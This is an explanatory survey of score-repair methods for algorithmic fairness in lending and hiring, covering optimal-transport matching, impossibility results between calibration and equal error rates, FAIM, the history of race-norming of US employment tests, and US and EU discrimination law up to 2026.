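Changing only the group in an applicant's file assumes that group membership has no effect on the rest of the file. If discrimination has lowered an A applicant's income, her counterpart in B should have a higher income. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Through Matching*, look for the counterpart among real people. They use a *transport map*, which assigns members of one group to members of the other so that the assigned people cover the whole second group evenly.

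Every model with parity implies a map that matches each person in one group with a counterpart in the other who gets the same score. Conversely, any model that gives matched people equal scores has parity, whichever map it uses. Two models with parity can therefore treat quite different pairs of people as equals. If a model's scores are known and the groups are the same size, the implied counterparts are the people with the same rank within their groups. A bank that adopts full repair thus accepts a matching based on scores alone, which may pair a young applicant from group A who has a steady job with a retired applicant from group B.

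Kim and colleagues first pair people from the two groups so that the average squared distance between their features is as small as possible, then train a model with a penalty on the score differences within pairs. Their method works during training, but a bank repairing scores after training could use the same distance, if it has access to applicants' features, to check how similar the people are whom its repair treats as equals. Of two models with similar parity and accuracy, they prefer the one whose implied counterparts are closer together. They also show that in a simple causal model, in which the groups' features differ only in average and spread, a person's counterpart in the closest matching has exactly the features that person would have had in the other group.

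Matching people with more similar counterparts should also improve parity in subgroups the developer never examined, because two similar people usually belong to the same subgroup. Kim and colleagues tested this on Dutch census-type records, with gender as the protected trait and the overall gap in average scores fixed at 0.12 for every method. Among married people, the gap in selection rates was 20 percentage points with matching and between 24 and 37 with three other training methods. Among unmarried people, it was 7 points with matching and 6 with the best alternative.

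They also measured how often a prediction stayed the same when they flipped only the protected trait. Matching did best on three of four datasets. On income data, for example, 93.5% of its predictions stayed the same, compared with 91.5% for the next best method. On the fourth dataset, which contains bank marketing records, another method did slightly better, with 97.8% against 97.2% for matching.

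They acknowledge that their notion of a counterpart differs from individual fairness. When the groups are far apart, even the closest matching between them pairs people who are dissimilar under an individual-fairness measure.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* gives a repair that matches people only with counterparts of equal ability. In its running example, a school predicts students' grades and has an estimate of each student's underlying ability. The repair sorts students into bands of similar ability and applies full repair within each band separately.

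A score is counterfactually fair if its distribution would be the same had the student belonged to another group but had the same ability. Under the paper's causal model, where ability does not depend on group, this is equivalent to parity within every ability level and also implies parity overall.

The difference from ordinary rank matching is clearest in a test on synthetic data, where a feature rose with ability in one group and fell with ability in the other. Ordinary rank matching paired the most able people in one group with the least able in the other. It reached parity overall but left a quarter of the original disparity between people of equal ability. Matching within ability levels removed both kinds of disparity but had 18% more prediction error than rank matching.

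On records of Black and White law students, the result depended heavily on whether the researchers estimated ability with a causal model or with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that infers hidden variables.

| Disparity left, as a share of the unrepaired model's | Ability from causal model | Ability from neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Between groups at equal ability | 0.9% | 20% |
| Between groups overall | 0.15% | 77% |

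Parity at every ability level produces overall parity only if the groups have the same distribution of estimated ability. Suppose the bank rated a quarter of group A and three quarters of group B as able, and in both groups gave able applicants an average score of 60 and the others 40. Group A would then average 45 and group B 55. The neural network's estimates probably still contained information about race, in which case the repair would treat part of the racial gap as a gap in ability.

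### The problem of the similarity measure

Kim and colleagues name the choice of similarity measure as an obstacle to individual fairness in practice. Petersen and colleagues could avoid much of this difficulty because their tasks made it obvious that names, pronouns and identity words should be ignored. Loan applicants differ in income, debts, job history and address, and it is less obvious which of these differences should count.

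A bank could ask people to judge how similar applicants are, but 10,000 applicants form about 50 million pairs. According to *FairExpand* (2025), earlier graph methods, including Petersen and colleagues' repair, all assume that the similarity of every pair is known.

Even with a good distance, the bank must choose a threshold for how close two people must be to count as neighbours. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) examines this choice, measuring individual fairness by the difference between a person's score and the weighted average of her neighbours' scores. If the threshold is too small, many people have no neighbours and their difference is automatically zero, so an applicant unlike anyone else appears to be treated perfectly fairly. If it is too large, the graph links people who are not alike.

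Zhao and Ng acknowledge other weaknesses in the measure. An applicant who scores 50 and has two equally similar neighbours, one at 30 and one at 70, has a difference of zero, although she is 20 points from both. Her result can also change when other people join the pool, even if her own score stays the same. Zhao and Ng therefore advise reporting how many people have neighbours. On income data, they also compared training with the plain penalty on linked pairs and training with a penalty on their own measure. At settings chosen to leave a similar share of people inconsistent with their neighbours, about 18%, both gave a balanced accuracy of 73% to 74%. The form of the penalty made little difference there, so the choice of neighbours is the more important decision.

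The standard approach is to measure similarity by the raw score, as Zehlike and colleagues do. Xu and Strohmer do the same to isolate the effect of the repair. This works for judging a parity repair, because it shows how far the repair separates people whom the model had scored alike. But it cannot guide a repair that aims for individual fairness. When the raw score defines similarity, raw scores already satisfy the Lipschitz condition, so there is nothing to correct.

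Xu and Strohmer apply the raw-score condition only to the repair step, and return to distances between people's features when they assess the model and the repair together. Ana and Beth, for example, have similar finances but raw scores of 24 and 64. Their raw scores are 40 points apart, so the bank can meet the raw-score condition by changing nothing. If similarity is measured by their finances instead, the model has treated two similar people very differently. The bank can use that measure only if it trusts something other than the score to judge who is similar.

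## When parity means equal error rates or calibration

Demographic parity compares the groups' scores without regard to who repays. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, warn that a lender with little data on one group can easily satisfy parity while choosing borrowers carelessly in that group, much like the earlier bank that lent by lot. They also object that if the groups repay at different rates, parity would stop even a lender with perfect foresight from lending to exactly the people who will repay. Equal error rates and calibration take outcomes into account when comparing the groups.

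### Criteria that use outcomes

Suppose the bank's raw scores are exactly right, so that 50% of applicants who score 50 repay, whichever group they belong to. Then 40% of A and 60% of B repay. These shares are the groups' *base rates*. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, define three criteria for scores of this kind:

- *Calibration within groups*: in each group, s% of the people with a score of s repay.
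- *Balance for the positive class*: people who repay have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people who default have the same average score in both groups.

Hardt and colleagues' criterion for yes-or-no decisions, *equalised odds*, requires the lender to accept the same share of repayers in every group (the true positive rate) and the same share of defaulters (the false positive rate). *Equal opportunity* is weaker and requires only equal true positive rates.

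| | Raw, A | Raw, B | Full repair, A | Full repair, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, everyone | 40 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Average score, repayers | 43.3 | 65 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Average score, defaulters | 37.8 | 52.5 | 47.2 | 43.8 |
| Share of people scoring 50 who repay | 50% | 50% | 40% | 60% |

The raw scores are calibrated but fail both balance criteria, and the average defaulter in B scores higher than the average repayer in A. Full repair destroys the calibration and reverses the gap between the two groups' defaulters. It does balance the repayers, because a borrower with a repaired score of r has a 0.8r% chance of repaying in A and a 1.2r% chance in B. Both chances rise in proportion to r, so repayers have the same score distribution in both groups. With other score distributions, full repair would not balance the repayers.

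### Why the criteria conflict

Write x for the average score of defaulters and y for that of repayers, on a scale from 0 to 1. If both balance criteria hold, x and y are the same in each group. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people who repay. For the bank this gives one equation per group:

A: 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4

B: 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.2(y − x) = 0.2, so y − x = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every repayer must score 1 and every defaulter 0, which is perfect prediction. The same holds for any two different base rates. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical, and the bank can satisfy all three criteria by giving everyone the base rate as a score. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that scores can nearly meet all three criteria only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base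 rates are nearly equal.

The theorem explains a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores were calibrated. Both claims could be true because the recorded reoffending rates of the two groups differed.

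Parity also conflicts with these criteria. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that if base rates differ, no score has both parity and calibration, and a score with both parity and equalised odds carries no information about who will repay. Approximate versions are limited too. For yes-or-no decisions, the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates must be at least the base-rate gap times the difference between a group's true and false positive rates. If the bank accepts 60% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in A, this sum must be at least 8 percentage points.

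Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, turn the conflict into an equation. For any score that is calibrated over the whole population,

weighted miscalibration within groups + weighted balance gaps = mean squared error × d

where d is B's share of all repayers minus its share of all defaulters. For the bank d is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The raw scores have a mean squared error of 0.218, so the total is 0.0437, all of it in the balance gaps. Full repair raises the error to 0.229 and the total to 0.0458. Miscalibration now contributes 0.05, and the reversed gap among defaulters subtracts 0.004. The repair has moved the unfairness from one criterion to another and added about 5%. Elzayn and Goldin saw much the same on the COMPAS data, where methods from two standard toolkits tended to lower one measure, raise another and increase the total.

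### Equal error rates by coin toss

Hardt and colleagues repair decisions after training. For each group, they plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cutoff. Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same two rates, but the curves may meet only where the lender accepts everyone or no one. The lender can reach other points by randomising between two cutoffs within a group. Applicants above both cutoffs get a loan, and a random draw decides for those in between.

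The bank needs such a coin toss. A's scores are less spread out than B's, so they separate repayers from defaulters less well. If the bank funds a quarter of all applicants, its best choice in A is a cutoff of 50.6, which accepts 32.5% of repayers and 17.5% of defaulters. In B, a cutoff of 75.9 would accept the same share of repayers but only 10% of defaulters. Equalised odds therefore requires the bank to select less accurately in B. The lottery that involves the fewest people gives every B applicant who scored above 57 a 48% chance of a loan. A B applicant who scored 90 then has the same chance as one who scored 58, and two B applicants with identical files can get opposite decisions.

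The average chance of repaying among the bank's borrowers falls to 65%, compared with 69% under full repair and 75% with no repair. Equal opportunity doesn't require a coin toss. For this bank, the cutoffs of 50 and 75 that produce parity also accept the same share of repayers in each group, about 34%.

On real credit scores, parity reduced profit more than equal opportunity or equalised odds did. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US scores from 2003 and compared four racial groups. They assumed a loan was profitable only if the borrower had at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account. A single cutoff for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and parity 69.8%.

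Equalised odds forces the lender to judge every group as poorly as the one it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues regard this as a good incentive, because the lender bears the cost and can invest in better data. But it also harms the good borrowers in B who lose the coin toss. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) adds that the same person may get a different decision on a second try. A lender can avoid the coin toss by accepting a small gap between groups. According to *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024), exact group fairness generally needs randomness for reasonably accurate decisions, but approximate fairness does not.

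### Calibrated scores by withholding information

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, studied how far calibrated scores can also satisfy equalised odds. They found that a lender can equalise only one of these across groups: the average score of repayers, the average score of defaulters, or a weighted combination of the two kinds of error. Equalising any two would again require perfect prediction.

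Their repair makes the better-predicted group's scores worse. It picks a random share α of that group and gives each person picked the group's base rate in place of her own score. To balance the repayers, with B as the better-predicted group,

α = (B's repayer average − A's repayer average) / (B's repayer average − B's base rate)

This is impossible with the bank's ordinary scores. A's repayers average 43.3, but giving everyone in B its base rate would lower the average for B's repayers only to 60. Balancing the defaulters also fails, because those in B average 52.5, and giving everyone in A its base rate would raise the average for A's defaulters only to 40.

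Now suppose the bank buys a much more accurate model that gives everyone a calibrated score of either 10 or 90. Each group has 80 applicants, and the base rates are still 40% and 60%. Then α = (85 − 77.5) / (85 − 60) = 0.3.

| | A | B before | B after, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a score of 10 | 50 | 30 | 21 |
| Applicants with a score of 60 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Applicants with a score of 90 | 30 | 50 | 35 |
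| Average score, repayers | 77.5 | 85 | 77.5 |
| Average score, defaulters | 15 | 22.5 | 33.75 |

B's scores are still calibrated, since 60% of the people who now score 60 will repay. But with a cutoff of 70, 15 of B's 50 best applicants lose their loans by chance, while others who had the same score keep theirs. No score in A changes, so this is levelling down. The gap among defaulters also grows from 7.5 points to 18.75.

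Pleiss and colleagues call the method unsatisfactory for these reasons, but they prove that no other calibrated repair meeting the condition has lower error if the bank cannot improve its model. On income data, their repair equalised the scores of high-earning men and women but widened the gap between low-earning men and women. It changed little for 906 heart patients, because a weighted mix of the two errors was already similar for middle-aged and older people. On COMPAS, the repair was impossible for the same reason as with the bank's ordinary scores. They advise choosing either calibration or equal error rates, and improving predictions for the worse-served group.

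The conflict can be avoided if the criteria need not apply to the same thing. Elzayn and Goldin cite a 2020 result by Reich and Vijaykumar that decisions based on a calibrated score can have equal error rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) first equalises error rates with a lottery and then adjusts the stakes of the decision, assuming that people's behaviour responds to them.

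### FAIM: three weights instead of one

The FAir Interpolation Method, or FAIM, lets a decision maker partly meet all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' criteria. It comes from Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Incompatibility*, and extends the Continuous Fairness Algorithm, which Zehlike also helped to develop. Three weights, θ^A for calibration, θ^B for the negative class and θ^C for the positive class, replace the single θ. They add up to 1 and can differ between groups. FAIM works in four steps:

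1. For calibration, replace each score with the share of people in that group with that score who turned out positive. The resulting scores form the group's first target distribution.
2. For the negative class, take only the people who turned out negative. Move their scores in both groups to a barycentre by matching ranks, and leave everyone else's scores alone. The whole group's scores now form its second target.
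3. Do the same with the people who turned out positive to get the third target.
4. At each within-group rank, average the scores in the three targets using the weights, and give that average to the person at that rank.

If the targets' scores at some rank are 48, 60 and 54, weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ give a score of 52.5. Like the earlier repairs that match ranks, the final map preserves the order of scores within each group.

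Keeping the order of scores within a group can also prevent calibration. In the earlier pool of 200 applicants, members of group A with a score of 60 repaid less often than those with 50. Calibration would have to put the 60s below the 50s, which FAIM's last step cannot do, even at θ^A = 1. FAIM also has no weight for keeping the raw scores or for parity. A bank whose scores are already calibrated can keep them by setting θ^A = 1, but no setting lets a bank keep miscalibrated scores.

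Zehlike and colleagues first tested FAIM on 100,000 synthetic people in two groups of about equal size. The model overrated the advantaged group and underrated the other so much that it was 6,250 times as likely to give a positive label to someone in the advantaged group, although the true ratio was 5.3. The false positive rate here is the share of uncreditworthy people offered credit.

| Weights | Accuracy | False positive rate, advantaged | False positive rate, disadvantaged |
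|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 85.2% | 86.9% | 0.0% |
| Calibration only | 88.5% | 56.0% | 3.2% |
| Negative class only | 87.9% | 39.2% | 1.6% |
| Positive class only | 86.5% | 91.8% | 7.4% |
| Equal weights | 88.3% | 56.0% | 5.7% |

Before the repair, the model rejected 99% of creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group. The repair lowered this to 39% with all the weight on the positive class and to 45% with equal weights. Equal weights also cut the ratio of positive labels to about 10. Accuracy rose in every setting, but only because the starting model was so biased.

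Zehlike and colleagues state that giving a criterion all the weight satisfies it exactly, but in the table the false positive rates are still 38 percentage points apart when the negative class gets all the weight. The last step is the likely cause. The second target moves only people who turned out negative, but a new applicant's outcome is unknown, so the final map has to move everyone in her group by rank.

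FAIM changed almost nothing on COMPAS, where scores run from 1 to 10 and 5 or more means high risk. With groups defined by gender, only people who scored 5 changed category. The calibration-only setting moved all the women with that score to low risk and left all the men at high risk, so a man and a woman with the same score got different labels. The other three settings moved both groups to low risk. This raised accuracy for these people from 47% to 53%, but mislabeled everyone among them who reoffended. Zehlike and colleagues recommend abandoning the COMPAS model rather than repairing it.

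The third test used 62,461 items of women's clothing from the online shop Zalando, collected in October 2021. The groups were brands with high and low visibility, and an item counted as relevant if enough of the customers who saw it clicked on it.

| Weights | Relevant items missed, high / low visibility | Irrelevant items promoted, high / low visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 76% / 99% | 12% / 0.2% |
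| Calibration only | 40% / 81% | 36% / 5.5% |
| Negative class only | 81% / 91% | 9.5% / 2.3% |
| Positive class only | 80% / 90% | 9.9% / 2.7% |
| Equal weights | 71% / 88% | 15% / 3.3% |

Calibration found many more relevant items from both kinds of brand, but the gap between their miss rates widened from 23 to 42 percentage points. The two balance settings narrowed the gap to 9 points, partly by missing more items from well-known brands.

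### The need for true outcomes

Unlike a parity repair, FAIM and the repairs of Hardt and Pleiss require data on how past cases turned out. With a cutoff of 60, the bank has never lent to anyone in A, so it has no repayment records for A and cannot check calibration or balance. Zehlike and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem in the Zalando data, where items that customers rarely see have little chance to collect clicks. Biased records are also a risk, because FAIM treats them as accurate. Zehlike and colleagues advise using FAIM only where outcomes are reliable, and suggest parity or similar policies where they are not.

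They also concede that a mixture of the three criteria might make all three worse at once, though they expect this only in pathological cases and did not see it in their tests. Elzayn and Goldin's equation shows that if the scores are calibrated over the whole population before and after the repair, and every violation disadvantages the same group, all three can worsen together only if the scores become less accurate. A bank that uses FAIM can therefore watch for this by tracking its prediction error, provided it has the outcomes to measure it.

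## Choosing the parameter: reasons, law and who decides

The mathematics of partial repair gives no reason to prefer one value of θ over another. A decision maker has to choose the value on other grounds, and the law often narrows the choice.

### Reasons for a high or a low θ

The choice of θ depends first on how far the decision maker trusts the raw scores. Zehlike and colleagues recommend a small θ when she is confident that the scores are free of bias, and a large one when she suspects bias and has no reliable outcomes to check the scores against. A high θ helps only with bias between the groups, so a bank that also doubts the ranking within group A needs a better model.

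The purpose of the decision matters too. Zehlike and colleagues lean towards a high θ for scholarships, because they open future opportunities, and for college admissions, large loans and basic needs such as housing and health insurance. They favour a low θ for awards, because these recognise past achievement, and tentatively put job applications and small credit lines closer to awards. But hiring differs from giving awards, because employers look at past work mainly to predict future work, and a job can determine someone's income for years.

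Hacker and colleagues later adopted a stricter test, under which they would choose a low θ only if confidence in the scores is high and the decision does not affect basic resources or capabilities. A bank that trusts its scores completely could therefore still have a reason to repair them for mortgages, though the repair would redistribute loans rather than correct an error.

These reasons can show whether to raise or lower the parameter, but not what value to give it. The closest thing to a worked setting is for FAIM, the method with three weights. For small loans, Zehlike and colleagues suggest a weight of 0.5 on calibration, 0.35 on equal scores for people who would repay and 0.15 on equal scores for people who would default. They reason that a wrongful refusal does more harm than a default when little money is at stake. For large loans with little collateral, they would weight equal scores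 for repayers less than equal scores for defaulters. Their argument doesn't determine whether the repayers' weight for small loans should be 0.35 or 0.3.

### Separate strengths and the lost lead

A bank may also have reason to treat some groups' scores as more distorted than others'. Zehlike and colleagues imagine evidence of bias against Black applicants and against male applicants, with a still larger bias against Black men. They would give Black men a higher θ than the other three groups. Using several values of θ takes more evidence than using one, because the bank claims to know whose scores contain the error as well as how much of the gap is error.

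Full repair can hurt a group that usually scores lower in a year when it does unusually well. Suppose A is such a group, and this year its scores are spread evenly from 50 to 90 while B's run from 30 to 70. Full repair takes 10 points from everyone in A and gives 10 to everyone in B. The bank can avoid this by setting θ to 0 in such years, or by guaranteeing A a minimum share of the top places, which changes nothing when A already has that share. Either way, the rule protects A's lead but not B's, so the bank can no longer describe it as a neutral correction of scores.

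### Full repair in US employment offices

Score repair is older than machine learning. State employment offices in the United States used to test job seekers with the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) and refer the best scorers to employers. By 1980 the US Employment Service, the federal agency that supported these offices, wanted to use the test for nearly all jobs. The psychologist Gottfredson (1994), a critic of what followed, writes in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* that the agency feared employers would avoid the test, because Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below.

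So the agency converted each raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own group: Black, Hispanic or "other", which was mostly white and Asian. For one family of skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became:

| Group | Reported percentile |
|---|---|
| Black | 79 |
| Hispanic | 62 |
| Other | 38 |

This is full repair by rank, with a common distribution that runs evenly from 0 to 100. Offices referred people in order of these percentiles. In another job family, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a 70, so they had the same priority.

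The Justice Department threatened to sue for reverse discrimination. In 1986 the two agencies agreed that the Employment Service would stop expanding the system until a National Academy of Sciences committee had studied it. The committee's report, the National Research Council's *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989), defended adjusted scores in its chapter on referral, *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, because the test predicted job performance only modestly, with a correlation of about 0.3. Many people who score low on such a test would do the job well, and these people are more common in groups with lower average scores.

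The committee illustrated this with 91 white and 45 Black carpenters who already had jobs. Among the carpenters whose supervisors rated them as good, 15% of the white carpenters and 50% of the Black carpenters failed the test. Among all who passed, 13% of the white carpenters and 38% of the Black carpenters were poor workers. The first comparison makes the test look unfair to Black workers, and the second makes it look unfair to white workers. This is the same conflict between equal error rates and calibration that computer scientists proved theorems about decades later.

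To give equally good workers an equal chance, the committee derived an adjustment that depends on the quality of the test. Let m be the gap between the groups' average test scores in standard deviations, and r the correlation between test and performance. The test then predicts a performance gap of r · m. Among workers who perform equally well, the average test gap is

m − r · (r · m) = (1 − r²) · m

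Adding this amount to every score in the lower group leaves a gap of r² · m. If both groups' scores are equally spread out, applicants end up in the same order as under partial repair with

θ = 1 − r²

| Correlation between test and performance (r) | θ |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0 |

This θ comes from data rather than a general feeling about bias, and it falls to zero as the test approaches perfection. However, it is only the strength that gives equally able people equal chances of referral. It also depends heavily on r, and Gottfredson argued that the committee had underestimated the test's validity and so exaggerated the adjustment.

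The committee also estimated what the adjustments would cost if the offices referred 20% of majority applicants:

| Referral by | Minority applicants referred | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 4% | 0.22 |
| Within-group percentile | 20% | 0.20 |
| Adjustment of (1 − r²) · m | 19% | 0.20 |

The loss was larger, a drop from 0.23 to 0.18, if the test slightly overstated Black workers' performance, as some of the studies suggested. The committee judged that the harm raw-score referral would do to minority applicants was far out of proportion to the gain in performance, and recommended keeping some adjustment.

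It also proposed a compromise: referring everyone who qualified on either the raw or the adjusted ranking. In its example, an employer with two openings who asked for four candidates would see six. Nobody would lose a referral, but white candidates would face more competition for the two jobs.

Gottfredson replied that the committee had presented a political preference as a scientific finding. She also pointed out that the adjustments are justified as help for able workers with low scores but mostly help others, because an office that refers from the top down gives the extra places to the highest scorers in each minority group. The same is true of every repair that preserves the order of scores within each group. A repair can correct a group's rate of wrongful rejection, but it cannot identify the individuals whom the test misjudged.

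Another weakness, a practical one, was that the conversion tables came from national samples of workers, not from the people applying for a given job. The committee applied the method to workers in 72 jobs, setting the cutoff to accept half of the majority workers. In the median job, the method accepted 55% of minority workers, but this share varied widely between jobs.

Congress ended the debate with the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The president had vetoed a civil rights bill in 1990, and when its sponsors tried again the next year, they accepted a ban on adjusted scores under pressure to show that the new bill did not impose quotas. Section 106 of the Act makes it unlawful, when selecting or referring people for jobs or promotion, to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.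 The ban has no threshold, so even θ = 0.01 violates it.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in US law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against job discrimination, contains two rules that push θ in opposite directions. The first bans *disparate treatment*, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. The second bans *disparate impact*, which means using a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes one group and that the employer cannot justify by the needs of the job. The Supreme Court established the second rule in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), holding that a test may not decide who gets a job unless it reasonably measures job performance. Congress wrote that rule into Title VII in 1991, in the same act that banned adjusted scores.

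The four-fifths rule of thumb comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), under which federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A rate this low is a reason for scrutiny but does not establish liability, since the employer can still show that the test is valid. Parity in test scores would remove the evidence, but adjusting scores differently by group is disparate treatment. An employer with a ratio below 80% therefore has to improve the test, replace it or justify it.

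Since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the impact rule. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) recounts that Executive Order 14281 told agencies in April 2025 to give disparate impact cases low priority. The Office of Rep. Bobby Scott cites reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, was to end investigations based only on disparate impact by September.

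On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of the impact rule, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. The department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid liability. Former EEOC leaders responded, according to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, that the Supreme Court has long treated the two rules as compatible and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, defends the impact rule in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* as one of the few existing checks on automated hiring, because it forces employers to ask whether a screening tool measures what the job requires.

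The opinion binds federal agencies, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026), but it is not a court ruling. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private lawsuits and state-law claims survive. The EEOC also planned to repeal the guidelines. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported in July that the agency projected a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Repeal would remove the four-fifths benchmark from the agency's rules, but the impact provision would remain in Title VII, which only Congress can change.

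Courts still hear claims of both disparate impact and disparate treatment. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed applicants over 40 to proceed together against Workday, whose software screens job applications, on a claim of disparate impact by age. A month later, in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group do not need stronger evidence than anyone else to prove disparate treatment. So a member of the higher-scoring group who is denied a job because of a repair can sue on the same terms as a member of the lower-scoring group.

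### Positive action in EU law

EU law also separates direct from indirect discrimination, but it has no official four-fifths rule. Zehlike and colleagues report that legal scholars put the threshold for legal risk at about 75%. The bank lending to a quarter of its applicants would need θ = 0.86 to meet that threshold, compared with 0.89 for the US four-fifths threshold.

A company can defend a disparity as a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Hacker and colleagues argue that the defence depends on where the gap comes from. If it comes from faulty training data, it is hard to defend, because the company should have borne reasonable costs to avoid it. If the groups really differ in a quality that matters for the decision, the defence is easier. Whether the gap is error or fact therefore determines θ on moral grounds and also affects the legal risk of not repairing.

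Repairing has its own legal risk, because it favours some people on account of their group. The EU's Court of Justice worked out the limits in cases about public jobs:

- In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented.
- In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar preference because the employer had to consider each candidate's circumstances and could still choose the man.
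- In *Badeck* (2000) it was more lenient about steps that come before the final choice, such as places in training and at interviews.

Zehlike and colleagues think their algorithm can meet the *Marschall* standard. It uses no fixed quota and starts from each candidate's own score, and they would add a human who can overrule the result. This seems optimistic, because *Kalanke* and *Marschall* concerned equally qualified candidates, whereas a repair also moves people ahead of others who scored higher. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) the court rejected a Swedish rule that preferred sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex over better-qualified ones. A repair would need evidence that the raw scores misstate qualifications, and therefore that the people it promotes are not less qualified.

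Hacker and colleagues argue roughly that EU law must allow a company to change scores that would otherwise discriminate without justification. If it did not, the limits on positive action would force the company to break the ban on discrimination. They doubt that the company may go further when a gap in scores between groups reflects a real difference.

They also question the distinction between *Badeck* and *Marschall*, which makes changes during a model's design easier to justify than changes to its finished scores. A training penalty can overshoot and leave the favoured group worse off than intended, whereas the effect of a repair is known precisely. They propose a milder version of *Marschall* that would allow either kind of change if humans review the cases that need it, such as that of a rejected applicant in particular hardship. No court had adopted this standard when they proposed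 it in 2020.

A repair by ethnicity also needs data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring and hiring, process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, avoid sharing them with third parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

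The deletion duty suits a one-off change to a model better than a repair, because a repair needs every new applicant's group for as long as it is in use. The exception also covers only providers, and a bank that buys its scores is usually only a user. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to users and to systems that are not high-risk, so a bank has to check which version of the text applies. Sex and age are not sensitive data in this legal sense, so a repair by sex does not need the exception.

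### Is any θ above 0 lawful?

**Hiring.** In the US, section 106 seems to rule out any group-by-group repair of test scores. Hacker and colleagues also consider repair after scoring hard to justify there. It is unclear whether a model's rating of a résumé counts as an "employment related test", which the act does not define. It is safer to assume that it does, because the ban covers altering test results in any way.

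Lawyers who think the law leaves more room point to the design stage. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven could not discard a promotion exam because of racial differences in the results without strong evidence that keeping it would be illegal. Hacker and colleagues read the decision as more lenient towards employers who consider group effects while designing a test. On that reading, the law could protect the choice of a fairer model, but not the continued use of a map that treats each applicant according to race.

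A second argument rests on two Supreme Court decisions, *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), which allow some voluntary affirmative action plans. Both still stand, according to J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026), but neither concerned adjusted test scores, and Congress passed its ban after both decisions. The EEOC withdrew its guidelines on such plans in the summer of 2026, which also removed the defence of having relied on them in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).

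**Credit.** The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by race or sex in credit transactions. If the bank's groups were racial, a B applicant whose score fell from 60 to 50 in the repair could say that the bank lowered it because of her race. Leaving the scores alone would carry little legal risk for the bank, at least from the federal regulator, since the CFPB's 2026 rule ended liability for unequal effects under the act. The act permits special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but commercial lenders must follow the CFPB's standards for them, and this exception does not cover repairs to ordinary credit scores.

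The AI Act requires EU lenders to use credit models that are sufficiently accurate and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Banking rules separately require statistical models to have "good predictive power". Zehlike and colleagues, in their FAIM paper, argue that the law cannot demand the impossible, so a court should accept a reasonable compromise. That argument helps a bank that keeps some disparity for the sake of accuracy more than one that scores people by ethnicity to remove a disparity.

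In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when statistics supported the difference. Zehlike and colleagues suggest that a car insurer could comply by setting θ = 1 between men and women, which gives both sexes the same distribution of risk scores. But the underlying directive bans differences in individuals' premiums that result from using sex as a factor. Under full repair, a man and a woman with the same raw risk score pay different premiums solely because of their sex. On a literal reading, θ = 1 therefore violates the directive.

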